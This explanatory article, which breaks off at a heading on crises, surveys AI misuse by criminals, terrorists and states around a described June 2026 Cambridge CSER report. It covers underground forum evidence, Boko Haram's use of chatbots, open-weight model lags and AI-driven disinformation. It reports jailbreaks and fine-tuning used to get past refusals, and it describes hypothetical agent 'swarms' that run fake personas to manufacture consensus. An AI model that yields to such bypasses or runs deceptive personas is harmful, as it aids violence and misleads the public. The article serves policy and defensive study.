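# The Cambridge CSER report of June 2026 on AI-accelerated disinformation, fraud, and biological and chemical threats

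## What is the report, and what has been made public?

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge studies threats that could end humanity or bring down civilisation. According to a brief description, it published a report in June 2026 on how artificial intelligence (AI) could empower criminals, terrorists and "rogue states", a contested label for governments that others accuse of defying international rules. The dangers listed in that description are cyberattacks, faster disinformation online, fraud, and biological and chemical threats. All are forms of misuse, in which a person or group deliberately uses an AI system to do harm.

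Web and news searches up to early December 2026 found neither the report nor any coverage of it, so its exact title, authors, length, funding, method, argument and recommendations are unknown. The description may not even refer to a new document, because CSER co-wrote a widely publicised report on the same theme in 2018, which the university announced in almost the same words.

### CSER

Martin Rees, an astrophysicist and then Astronomer Royal, founded CSER in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Rees had argued since the start of the century that humans were the first species to hold the planet's future in their hands. The founders aimed, in words still on CSER's *About us* page, to steer "a small fraction of Cambridge's great intellectual resources" towards giving humanity a long-term future. The first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September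 2015. CSER later put its full-time team at fourteen, a small number for a centre that covers biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk. Since 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which also houses the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a ten-year, £10 million venture that CSER launched in 2016.

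Much of CSER's work is bringing specialists together. It has held more than thirty workshops, on subjects such as the Biological Weapons Convention (the treaty that bans those weapons) and gene drives (genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would allow). In 2015 its staff helped organise a conference in Puerto Rico that led to an open letter in which thousands of research leaders backed work on safe AI. The University of Cambridge, in *Existential risk*, lists ethics, political philosophy and the philosophy of science among the fields the centre's research draws on most. The university also credits CSER with getting governments and AI companies to pay more attention to extreme risks and to introduce measures against them, though it is judging its own centre.

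CSER's interest in biology predates the current wave of AI. Its researchers once ran a horizon scan, a structured exercise for spotting new developments early, in which 30 European and American experts helped identify 20 emerging issues in biological engineering. They presented the results to the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2017 and, a year later, to the scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the ban on chemical arms. In an August 2026 article in Physics Today, Rees named an engineered pandemic as one of his two worst nightmares, along with a breakdown of the global electricity and internet networks. He explained that outsiders can tell when someone is building a nuclear weapon, but "a lone person in a lab can create a pathogen". A CSER warning about biological weapons would fit these concerns. Fraud is a more surprising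 topic for the June report, since it isn't expected to end civilisation.

### The 2018 report

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence: Forecasting, Prevention, and Mitigation* was published on 21 February 2018. It grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford a year earlier, according to Silicon UK, and is 98 pages long, according to ITPro's *Hackers could 'weaponise AI', with devastating consequences*. The University of Cambridge's official announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, gives the number of authors as 26, while Insurance Journal's *Artificial Intelligence Raises Real Risks from Malicious Hackers, Rogue States* (2018) gives it as 25. CSER worked on the report with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. RTÉ also listed as contributors OpenAI, then a non-profit research company; the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group; and the Center for a New American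 Security, a Washington think tank. Miles Brundage, of the Oxford institute, said the reason for the project was that the literature had a gap on malicious use.

The authors sorted the threats into three domains: digital, physical and political security. In a sentence that the university put at the top of its announcement, they asked readers to consider superhuman "hacking, surveillance, persuasion, and physical target identification". Hacking belongs to the digital domain, surveillance and persuasion to the political one, and target identification to the physical one, where the standard example was a drone that picks out its victim.

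According to Insurance Journal's summary, AI would make it possible in each domain to carry out attacks that are at once large in scale, finely targeted and highly efficient. The combination matters because an attacker without automation has to choose between sending one crude message to a million people and spending a day studying one person to write something that person will believe. Software that does the studying and the writing removes the need to choose. The argument depends only on careful versions of existing crimes taking less effort, not on new kinds of crime.

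The University of Cambridge summarised the resulting forecasts as rapid growth in cybercrime and in the misuse of drones, and an unprecedented rise in the use of bots (automated accounts) to manipulate elections, the news agenda and social media. Verdict picked out three of the more lurid scenarios: attackers using AI to develop weapons capabilities, non-state groups bombing from the air with consumer drones, and rogue states hacking into another country's security apparatus to spread disinformation or leak secrets.

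Accounts of the forecast's time horizon differ. Insurance Journal reported that it covered plausible developments within five years, while Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director and a co-author, told the press it covered the next five to ten. The university's announcement referred to "the coming decade". The shortest of these periods ended in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT launched, and the longest ends in early 2028. The forecast was written before general-purpose chatbots were available, so its authors had to imagine much of the technology that a writer in 2026 can test.

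Their recommendations were mostly about how people should work together. They asked policymakers and technical researchers to prepare jointly for malicious use, and AI researchers to take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that the same result can be used for good or harm. They also wanted the field to re-examine cybersecurity, build a culture of responsibility and explore new models of openness. The last proposal was the most sensitive because AI researchers had a strong habit of publishing everything, and a new model of openness might well mean publishing less.

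The June 2026 description names the same actors as the 2018 publicity. "Rogue states, criminals, and terrorists" is the university's own phrase from 2018, and CRASSH, a humanities research centre at Cambridge, repeated it on its blog. Old stories about the 2018 report also appear in searches with 2026 dates, so one could easily be mistaken for news. The lists of dangers match less closely. Disinformation is in both, and fraud could count as cybercrime, although the 2018 publicity did not emphasize it. Drones were prominent in 2018 but are missing from the 2026 description. Biological and chemical threats have no counterpart among the forecasts the university led with in 2018, and the closest match is Verdict's mention of unspecified "weapons capabilities".

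### A newer list, and some terms

The June list looks more like one from February 2026. The main independent comparison for what follows is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a 200-page review of the evidence on general-purpose AI and its risks, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and international organisations back it, according to techUK's *The release of the international AI safety report 2026* (2026), though it carries a disclaimer that its contents do not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or of any supporting government.

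It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories, which the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) has summarised. One category, malicious use, covers criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. These match the June description almost item for item. The similarity is some reason to think that somebody wrote the June list recently rather than copying it from the 2018 coverage, but it doesn't show who wrote it.

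The other two categories are malfunction, which includes unreliable systems and a possible loss of human control over them, and systemic risk, such as damage to the labour market or to people's autonomy. Intent separates misuse from both. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes criminals cloning executives' voices to trick victims into transferring money, which is misuse. If a company's own AI agent sends money to the wrong account because it misread an invoice, that is a malfunction, though the loss may be just as large.

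Someone can reject every prediction about superhuman machines and still think that AI will make criminals more dangerous. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*, from May 2026, sets out three views of AI. The first is that today's systems are overhyped, the second is that AI is a "normal technology", powerful but manageable, and the third is that it may be on the way to autonomous or superhuman systems that people could lose control of. The worry that capability will spread "to a wider set of actors" belongs to the second view.

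How much more dangerous AI makes someone depends on uplift, the extra ability it gives them compared with what they could do with other tools, such as a search engine. A model that recites a page of a chemistry textbook provides no uplift to a person who owns the textbook, however alarming the page looks. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare a group that has AI with one that doesn't. If 10 of 100 beginners complete a task with the internet alone, and 15 of another 100 complete it with the internet and an AI model, the uplift is five percentage points. Uplift also depends on the user's skill. An expert may gain nothing from advice that gets a beginner past the first obstacle, and a practised fraudster may gain only speed, though that can still be a substantial advantage.

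Uplift varies by model, and concern usually centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Because these models are general-purpose, a poisoner could consult the same one that helps a student with organic chemistry. A model stops being a frontier model when rivals overtake it, but it can still do everything it could before.

Developers try to stop harmful use with several layers of safeguards. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, use separate filters to check what goes in and what comes out, have staff or software monitor accounts for suspicious patterns over days or weeks, and ban users. Only the refusal training is part of the model itself. The other safeguards work because the model runs on computers that the developer controls, and every request has to pass through those computers.

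That condition does not hold for an open-weight model. The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and once a developer has published them, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and run it in private. The filters, monitoring and bans on the developer's own service no longer apply. The download does include the model's trained refusals, but *Beyond the Binary*, a study of policy on such models, explains why they offer limited protection. Users can get round them by fine-tuning (training the model a little further on examples they choose) or by jailbreaking (wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it). If the developer later discovers a problem, open-weight models "cannot be recalled" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026).

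According to the same study, open-weight models enable research and give more people access to powerful tools, and they are rapidly closing the performance gap with closed models. How soon they catch up matters for misuse, because the developer of a closed frontier model can quickly add a filter if it gives dangerous help, but nobody can do that once a downloadable model reaches the same level, whether months or years later.

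## Which actors does the report single out, and what are they doing with AI?

The description of the June report groups together criminals, terrorists and "rogue states", but they want different things from a chatbot. Most criminals want money. They have to find victims or customers, keep costs down and stay out of prison, so they have little reason to learn a new tool unless it earns them more. Terrorist groups want fear, publicity and political change, and some also want territory. They tend to lack specialists, and arrest does little to deter people who are prepared to die. They are more careful with equipment, because a failed device can waste months of preparation. States want intelligence, influence and military advantage. They already employ engineers, scientists and linguists, and their main risks are exposure and retaliation.

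Evidence about how much AI helps one kind of actor is a poor guide to how much it helps others. Suppose a chatbot can explain how to repair a broken radio. An insurgent group whose only technician died last month might gain a lot, but a government has its own technicians and a fraudster can buy another radio.

### Criminals

Some of the best evidence on criminals comes from what they write to each other. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. Some forums cover cybercrime in general, while others specialise in stolen accounts, video-game cheating, romance scams or "passive income" schemes. The researchers, from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, searched the archive for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (getting a chatbot to write software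 from a plain-language description). They kept whole threads because a reply often makes little sense without the post it answers. The final dataset had 97,895 threads, dating from November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, to December 2025.

They grouped these by topic with a statistical model and then read 3,203 of them closely: 300 picked at random, another 300 picked from across the topics, and 2,603 that a small language model had flagged as relevant. The random threads were essential because the language model had favoured long discussions of vibe coding, which are fairly rare, and had missed more common uses of AI that nobody had told it to look for.

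AI mainly helped people who could already program. They used it to look up errors and write routine code, often for legitimate jobs or hobbies. Beginners got much less out of it because they couldn't tell which part of a program had broken or what to ask for next. When one user posted a chatbot-assisted method for hiding malware, another replied that a security analyst facing such work would only need to work an hour a day.

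Sellers had also been advertising "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, which got a lot of press attention. Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access to these chatbots but no significant evidence that beginners had used them successfully. People who said they had developed one of the chatbots eventually admitted that it was only an unrestricted chatbot, and that anyone could get the same or better results from ChatGPT.

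Since the 2000s, cybercrime has reorganised around services. One group breaks into computers, another rents out networks of infected machines, and customers pay for the result without understanding how it works. They can hire a service to knock a website offline, and ready-made scripts circulate for most other purposes. The market had therefore largely removed the need to write code before AI could do it. These businesses are limited by the dull work of handling customers, moving money and keeping platforms from banning their accounts. AI has made the most difference in schemes that already ran at high volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams.

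The researchers later extended the sample to 10 July 2026 and found that forum users had been using Claude widely for coding since January, much like the legitimate software industry. Newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. In a typical thread, someone now announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that it made no money. Nobody gains much of an advantage if everyone's coding improves at once, and several users reported falling prices for their services.

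All of this evidence comes from forums that anyone can join, so it leaves out invitation-only groups and organised crime. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming the business, a trade in tools and tutorials would have appeared on the open forums by now. This argument is good for hacking tools, which people have always sold there, but weaker for more professional fraud, because they suspect that groups they cannot observe carry out the deepfake scams against companies.

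AI developers run the models, so they can see some of those people. Anthropic, which makes Claude, studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary, 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic chose the accounts because they had misbehaved, so the percentage describes what banned users did, not how common such users are. A request for malware also doesn't show that the malware worked, or that it worked better than the free version. The finding is compatible with the forum result if a fairly small number of competent people do most of the damage.

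Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards work, which they admit is surprising in a paper so critical of the industry. From late 2024, forum users had trouble finding jailbreaks, and those they found usually lasted a week or less. A determined person could still get through, but someone running a scheme that earns pennies per victim needs thousands of answers a day and can't put that much effort into each one. Hughes and colleagues advise industry and the police not to panic. In the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, the researchers say the more immediate danger comes from companies and members of the public who adopt badly secured AI systems, which criminals can then attack with little skill.

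### Terrorists

Friction that makes spam unprofitable matters much less to a terrorist group, which may need only a few good answers. But until mid-2026, most researchers believed that terrorists used AI mainly for propaganda. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and not very sophisticated. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and repeats a warning that claims in this area often reflect "speculative worst-case scenarios rather than demonstrated use".

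Sceptics argue that generative AI speeds up terrorists' research and propaganda without changing much else, and history supports them. Terrorists took up television and social media quickly, because terrorism is partly a form of communication, but for attacks they have usually preferred whatever is cheap, simple and reliable. In the 1970s the Provisional IRA timed bombs with a Swiss device made to remind motorists when their parking meters ran out. Al-Qaeda spent heavily on chemical and biological research around the turn of the century but never showed a serious ability to use it. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist attacks launched with a few keystrokes, yet nobody has confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation, and attackers have used knives and vehicles instead.

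Sceptics also argue that jihadist groups in particular might lose standing with supporters if they consulted AI, because these groups prize religious authority. They add that many of these groups operate in places where few people use the internet, such as Chad, where only 13% of the population was online in 2025.

This case relies on published research, known plots and historical comparison. This is a sound way to check predictions against the record, but the record contains little about what happens inside a camp that no researcher has visited. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, tried to fill that gap by holding 57 face-to-face interviews in north-east Nigeria with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist insurgency whose two main factions are Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a rival usually known as JAS. She published the study in July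 2026. In December, she wrote in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, and that the group began using AI years ago.

In the findings detailed in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, former members said they used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks to identify captured military hardware, fix weapons, work on explosives, adjust tactics and review what had gone wrong. ADF Magazine reported that when trenches around military bases stopped their assaults, commanders asked AI how to cross them. The tools sometimes refused, but trained members could often get past the refusals.

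Both factions had set up AI units away from the front line. Ordinary fighters generally had no access to the AI systems, so they passed questions to commanders or to the unit, which queried the systems and sent back answers. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists, some of them linked to Islamic State, came to ISWAP's camps with laptops and gave practical lessons. One lesson drew 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. "They have really institutionalised it," Juelich told the news agency AFP, as eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reported.

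An arrangement like this also avoids the two obstacles that sceptics raise. A faction needs only a few people with internet access to serve hundreds of fighters, so low internet use in the surrounding country hardly matters. And the former commander quoted in the title of Juelich's report, "God has helped us, and so will AI", evidently had no religious objection.

Former members said AI had helped the group make stronger explosives and carry out better-coordinated attacks with smaller units, but Juelich did not measure the gain and does not claim that AI enabled any attack the group could not have carried out before. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men into battle and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. After those losses, commanders might well have reached that conclusion without AI. Juelich had no comparison group without AI, and people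 who have left an armed group may misremember or embellish.

According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, so what they said about 2025 may be second-hand. If that date is right, most of their experience was with models that are now at least two years old. Both the models and their safeguards have changed a great deal since, and Juelich did not test whether the same people could get past today's safeguards.

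The Boko Haram evidence does contradict the older view of how far terrorists have adopted AI. At least one major terrorist organisation systematically used it for much more than propaganda, at a time when outsiders saw little sign of this. There is much less disagreement about AI's effect. Juelich told the Washington Examiner, in *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), that AI served the group as an "operational assistant", and she thinks the attention paid to chemical and biological weapons has distracted people from such ordinary operational uses. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* also treats the technology as a multiplier of existing tactics. A sceptic could accept nearly all of this and still say that the nature of terrorism hasn't changed. But "no fundamental change" is a poor measure of harm, because improvements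 to existing tactics, such as better bombs, can still kill people.

Boko Haram also doesn't represent all terrorists. It has territory, commanders, foreign contacts and money for subscriptions, and a man planning an attack alone has none of these. The best-known example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow when police arrested him at Windsor Castle on Christmas Day 2021. He had discussed his plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend". The chatbot may have mattered to him as company, but he didn't need its technical advice to use a crossbow.

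Newer evidence on what an individual might get from AI comes from a US Government Accountability Office report of 18 November 2026, cited in Juelich's December article. Investigators prompted ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and got viable plans for terrorist attacks from all four. This is a serious failure of safeguards in current products, but viable plans alone don't establish uplift or show that an untrained person could carry them out.

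### States

AI mostly helps governments do more of what they can already do. An intelligence agency with fifty good hackers, for example, has plenty of skill but not enough hours. If software does the routine parts of a break-in, each hacker can supervise several at once. Hughes and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, note that the striking cases of AI-assisted hacking almost always involve states or groups linked to them. In one case that Anthropic reported, a cyber-espionage group used a coding assistant to run common, freely available tools on a larger scale, rather than to invent new ones. Critics answered that the attempts seemed to fail often. AI can also expand covert influence campaigns, which are limited by the number of translators and writers available.

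New methods may also appear first among states. Original attacks need research budgets and patient specialists, which the criminal underground lacks, so Hughes and colleagues expect innovation to come from security services, academic laboratories and security companies, and to spread slowly from there. Public evidence about states is thinner than about the other two groups and comes mainly from companies that caught somebody. A government that runs its own copy of a model on its own computers would not appear in any developer's records.

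The word "rogue" adds little to this. American officials popularised the term in the 1990s to describe governments such as those of Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. The State Department replaced "rogue states" with "states of concern" in 2000, and the next administration brought the older term back. No treaty defines it and no court applies it. Critics object that powerful countries use it for their adversaries while overlooking similar conduct by their friends, and some have applied it to the United States.

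The label is also a bad guide to who can do what with AI, because it reflects a government's reputation, while the ability to misuse AI depends on talent, computing power and intent. A country in good diplomatic standing can run a covert operation as well as a pariah can. States can also act like criminal groups. North Korean government hackers steal cryptocurrency with a state's resources and very little fear of arrest.

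### Open-weight models and the lag

So far, most of the documented misuse has involved ordinary online services. Every tool that the former Boko Haram members named is available as an online service. Forum users turned to downloadable models largely because jailbreaks for the mainstream ones kept failing, but complained that the downloadable models were slower, less capable and demanding to run. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that when it detects misuse, it can disable accounts and work with the police.

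Open-weight models, which are outside that control, are most useful to users who can pay for hardware and have reason to fear surveillance. This describes a sanctioned government or a well-funded criminal group better than a teenager with a laptop. The availability of these models also means that even the strictest developer can't protect everyone. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," Juelich said of the companies' safeguards.

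The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, estimated in July 2026 how long it takes for a closed model's capabilities to appear in an open-weight model, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares each new open-weight model with the closed model that performed about as well and counts the months between the two releases. On 70 short hacking problems, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On longer exercises in simulated computer networks, it matched only Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a lag of nearly seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

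The open models were also cheaper. A full run in a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight but got less far.

Those are all cyber tasks, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. Open-weight models trail by four to seven months on these tasks, but the lag could be shorter or longer in persuasion or biology.

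Even in hacking, the figure can be consistent with results that seem very different. In another UK-US test that July, Kimi K3, whose developer was about to release its weights, scored 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, as Shen reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). A model can be far behind in score but only a few months behind in time if its rivals have recently made a large jump, and AISI had seen some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that April, in two closed models.

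AISI's next result, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), supported this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, was released with open weights in November and performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. In December, AISI concluded that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, while the models anyone can download had become better at hacking.

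### More capable actors, or faster ones?

"Empower" could mean that AI enables people to do harm who otherwise could not, or that it makes those who already could faster and more productive. The forum evidence mostly supports the second meaning, as does the little public information about states. Boko Haram falls in between. It was among the world's deadliest armed groups long before chatbots, so AI did not create a new threat actor. But its members say AI gave them answers on engineering and tactics that they would otherwise have needed a specialist for or learned through dangerous mistakes. "Trial and error can kill you," one former fighter told Juelich. AI widened what an already capable organisation could attempt, though the group had to bring in trainers and build a bureaucracy to use it this way.

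There is little evidence outside laboratory tests that AI makes complete beginners dangerous, but that might change. Beginners on the forums failed because they had to steer the software and couldn't spot its mistakes. They would need much less skill with a model that can plan and carry out a long attack on its own, which is the ability AISI's network exercises test. The exercises are still easier than real attacks, and those AISI used in July had no active defenders. But the forum data also end in July 2026, four months before the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, so they can't show what beginners do with that model.

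*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major cyber, biological or chemical attack carried out with AI's help. It starts from the observation that leading developers and government institutes now treat such an attack as a credible concern. On ordinary crime, Hughes and colleagues note that most legitimate companies have not yet managed to hand whole jobs over to AI agents, and they think new criminal markets will probably follow once companies do.

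## How does AI speed up online disinformation, and what effect does it have?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert effort to change what a population thinks or does, and it can use true stories if fake personas spread them. The June description's "faster" disinformation could mean that operators write more quickly, that their material reaches people sooner, or that they respond to events more quickly. AI has certainly sped up the writing, but the evidence that more people see or believe the results is patchier.

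### The steps of an influence operation

Operators start by choosing an audience and something it already resents. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, describes Russian operators as systematically searching for grievances circulating in a country and then amplifying them. A chatbot can help by reading and repackaging local news. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes banned accounts that probably belonged to a private Chinese company working for provincial governments. The operators took a regional American newspaper's reporting on electricity prices and asked ChatGPT for comic strips and comments that blamed data centres. People were already worried about their bills, and without that worry the operators would have had little to exploit.

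AI saves the most labour in writing, apparently with little loss of quality. In one experiment with 8,221 people, listed in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 23 for genuine covert propaganda. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites a state-backed campaign that published more articles after it adopted AI, while a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility. But getting a text in front of people tends to cost more than producing it.

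AI translation lets a small team run a campaign in a country it barely knows. One network described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its members seem to have worked from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, among other places. Most wrote their prompts in Russian and got back comments in Argentinian Spanish. But grammatical text can still sound foreign or fail to fit local politics, and models are much weaker in many African languages than in English. Schroeder and colleagues point out that this weakness also hampers the software platforms use to detect manipulation in those languages, and that an operator can always hire a local.

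AI can also do some of the work of running fake accounts. The Rudnev operation's instructions required 20 posts a day from each account, and the Chinese company asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins across several platforms. AI can also keep each account's biography and manner consistent. Platforms still close accounts, and a replacement usually starts with no followers. A user whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to polish status reports on covert campaigns. According to one of these reports, platforms had removed almost 200 accounts within days of the start of a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister.

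The best evidence on amplification comes from something close to a natural experiment. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six different X accounts each posted one. The most successful tweet got more than 150,000 views from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least successful got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but since one model wrote them all from the same prompt, OpenAI reasonably concluded that the number of followers mattered more than the text.

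Operators without followers can reach readers by placing articles in news outlets. Another account, probably Russian, wrote articles for African news websites, many under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin". OpenAI found 53 articles with that byline. Norwegian library records contain no trace of Godsin's supposed doctorate from the University of Bergen.

The last step is adjusting the message to the response. The Chinese company's internal report on Facebook recommended repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences, as advertisers do. AI could shorten each round from days to minutes by reading the replies and rewriting the message immediately, but this works only if people reply. In the campaign against Takaichi, the operators replaced a hashtag with one in more natural Japanese, but the YouTube videos that carried it had single-digit views, too few to reveal much about Japanese opinion.

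### Swarms

Researchers call software that carries out all these steps with little human direction an AI swarm. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a coordinated system of AI agents that keep fairly stable identities or roles, share information, adapt to what happens around them and pursue an influence goal with some autonomy. A large number of accounts isn't enough to meet this definition. Ten thousand accounts that repost a central message on a schedule are a conventional botnet, and one person who uses a chatbot to write for fifty fake accounts is running an ordinary influence operation with better tools.

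An AI system could run a dozen accounts posing as parents in a town's Facebook group. One worries about a vaccine and two others agree. When a real parent objects, a fourth politely concedes the point and tries a different argument. The system records which argument was best received and passes it to its accounts in other towns. Members of the group would come away thinking that many of their neighbours shared a view that no real member held. Schroeder and colleagues consider this manufactured consensus a greater danger than the volume of false posts.

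The Cambridge CSER report divides AI-assisted influence into four levels. At the first, people use AI to write and translate. At the second, humans direct sets of distinct fake personas. At the third, agents change a campaign's messages and targets with less supervision, and at the fourth, swarms of agents revise their own intermediate goals. OpenAI's cases fit the first two levels. There is no clear evidence so far that anyone is running fully autonomous swarms at scale, though the components exist. Small downloadable models can already write short political messages in the voice of a given persona on ordinary hardware, but this is little evidence of what a whole campaign would cost.

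Schroeder and colleagues expect combinations of people and AI to come first, with local influencers or activists providing trusted accounts and judgement while AI writes the drafts. They focus on Africa, where even a good swarm would reach only part of the public directly. In 2025 about 36% of people in the region were online, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was still the most widely used source of news. But those online include many journalists, officials and religious leaders, who might repeat offline what they read.

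### Effort, exposure and effect

CREST has proposed a model that separates effort, exposure and effect. Effort is the work and resources that go into an operation, exposure is how many of the intended people come across it, and effect is what changes in their beliefs, feelings or behaviour. AI clearly increases the output from a given amount of effort, but nearly all of that output can fail to reach the intended people, and what does reach them can have almost no effect.

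The Chinese status reports provide rare inside evidence of that loss. According to one of them, a single unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, about 0.3%, drew more than 300 shares or comments. The same user claimed that 300 people worked on such operations in one province alone. If that unit had used AI to make ten times as many posts through the same unpopular accounts, most of the extra posts might also have drawn little response.

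Even the 0.3% measures attention, not persuasion. CREST criticises the common habit of judging operations by reach and engagement, metrics that marketers devised for other purposes. Automated accounts inflate the totals, and both platforms and users benefit from looking popular. The numbers may also miss real effects. CREST's researchers conclude that nobody has an adequate method for estimating what foreign influence operations do to Britain, so the government could easily overestimate or underestimate the harm. The operators may not know what effect they have either. CREST suggests that Russian operators probably believe their work succeeds and keep investing in it for that reason.

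OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 according to how far material spreads beyond where it began. The two China-linked campaigns in its June report, including the one about data centres, scored 1. Rybar, whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, scored a high 3. The Rudnev and Godsin operations both reached the low end of 4 because real news outlets had published some of their articles. The Rudnev posts on Facebook typically drew single-digit engagement, and "Dr Godsin" gained more from an editor who didn't check his credentials than from all his social media posts.

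In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, that published an index of national "sovereignty" that made Russia look good. Investigators checked 36 articles on its website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. The campaign looked respectable mainly because of an older method, stealing real scholarship. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of 3.

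These are all cases that OpenAI caught, and the company has an interest in showing that misuse of its products achieves little. One of the June campaigns also targeted OpenAI, spreading false claims that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

Some operations don't need a large audience. Chinese operators invented an obituary and a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian, and set up dozens of lookalike accounts to bury the real account of another critic, Hui Bo. The operators claimed that some of their targets had posted less or given up. If so, the operations severely affected a few people in a way that view counts would barely reflect.

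### What happens when the chatbot argues back

Most influence operations broadcast messages, but chatbots can also hold conversations, and there is far stronger evidence that these change people's views. The largest experiment is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, with 76,977 participants. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, conversations with AI moved people's agreement with positions on policy issues by about 12 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.8 points. Tailoring messages to the individual, a long-standing concern among commentators, made little or no difference in that study, although a few others have found gains of around three points.

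Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether skilled humans could match AI at persuasion, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a human or an AI persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers measured persuasion as the change in rating minus the change among people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

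Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, and the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 amateurs moved it by 7.2. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved it by 8.3 points after choosing the topics themselves and doing about eight hours of paid research. AI moved opinion 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

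The debaters then got eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised their score to 9.7, an improvement small enough to be due to chance, and still left them 4.1 points behind the AI. Debaters took 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

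In a covert operation, an account that answers in under a second with 300 words of statistics would soon be recognized as AI. To pass as human, it has to give up much of its advantage. It would still argue about as well as a coached champion, though, and an operator could run it in thousands of conversations at once.

The effect also extended beyond rating-scale answers to real donations. AI raised more than three times as much money for the charity Save the Children as professional canvassers did when both worked by text.

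In CREST's terms, the experiments guarantee exposure and then measure effect, but most operations fail at exposure. The participants had agreed to take part and stayed for several rounds of messages, whereas an operator has to persuade a stranger to start talking and then keep rivals from answering. Outside a laboratory, people also hear other views and have more to lose from changing their minds. Researchers don't yet know whether AI is as good at spreading false beliefs as true ones.

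### Crises

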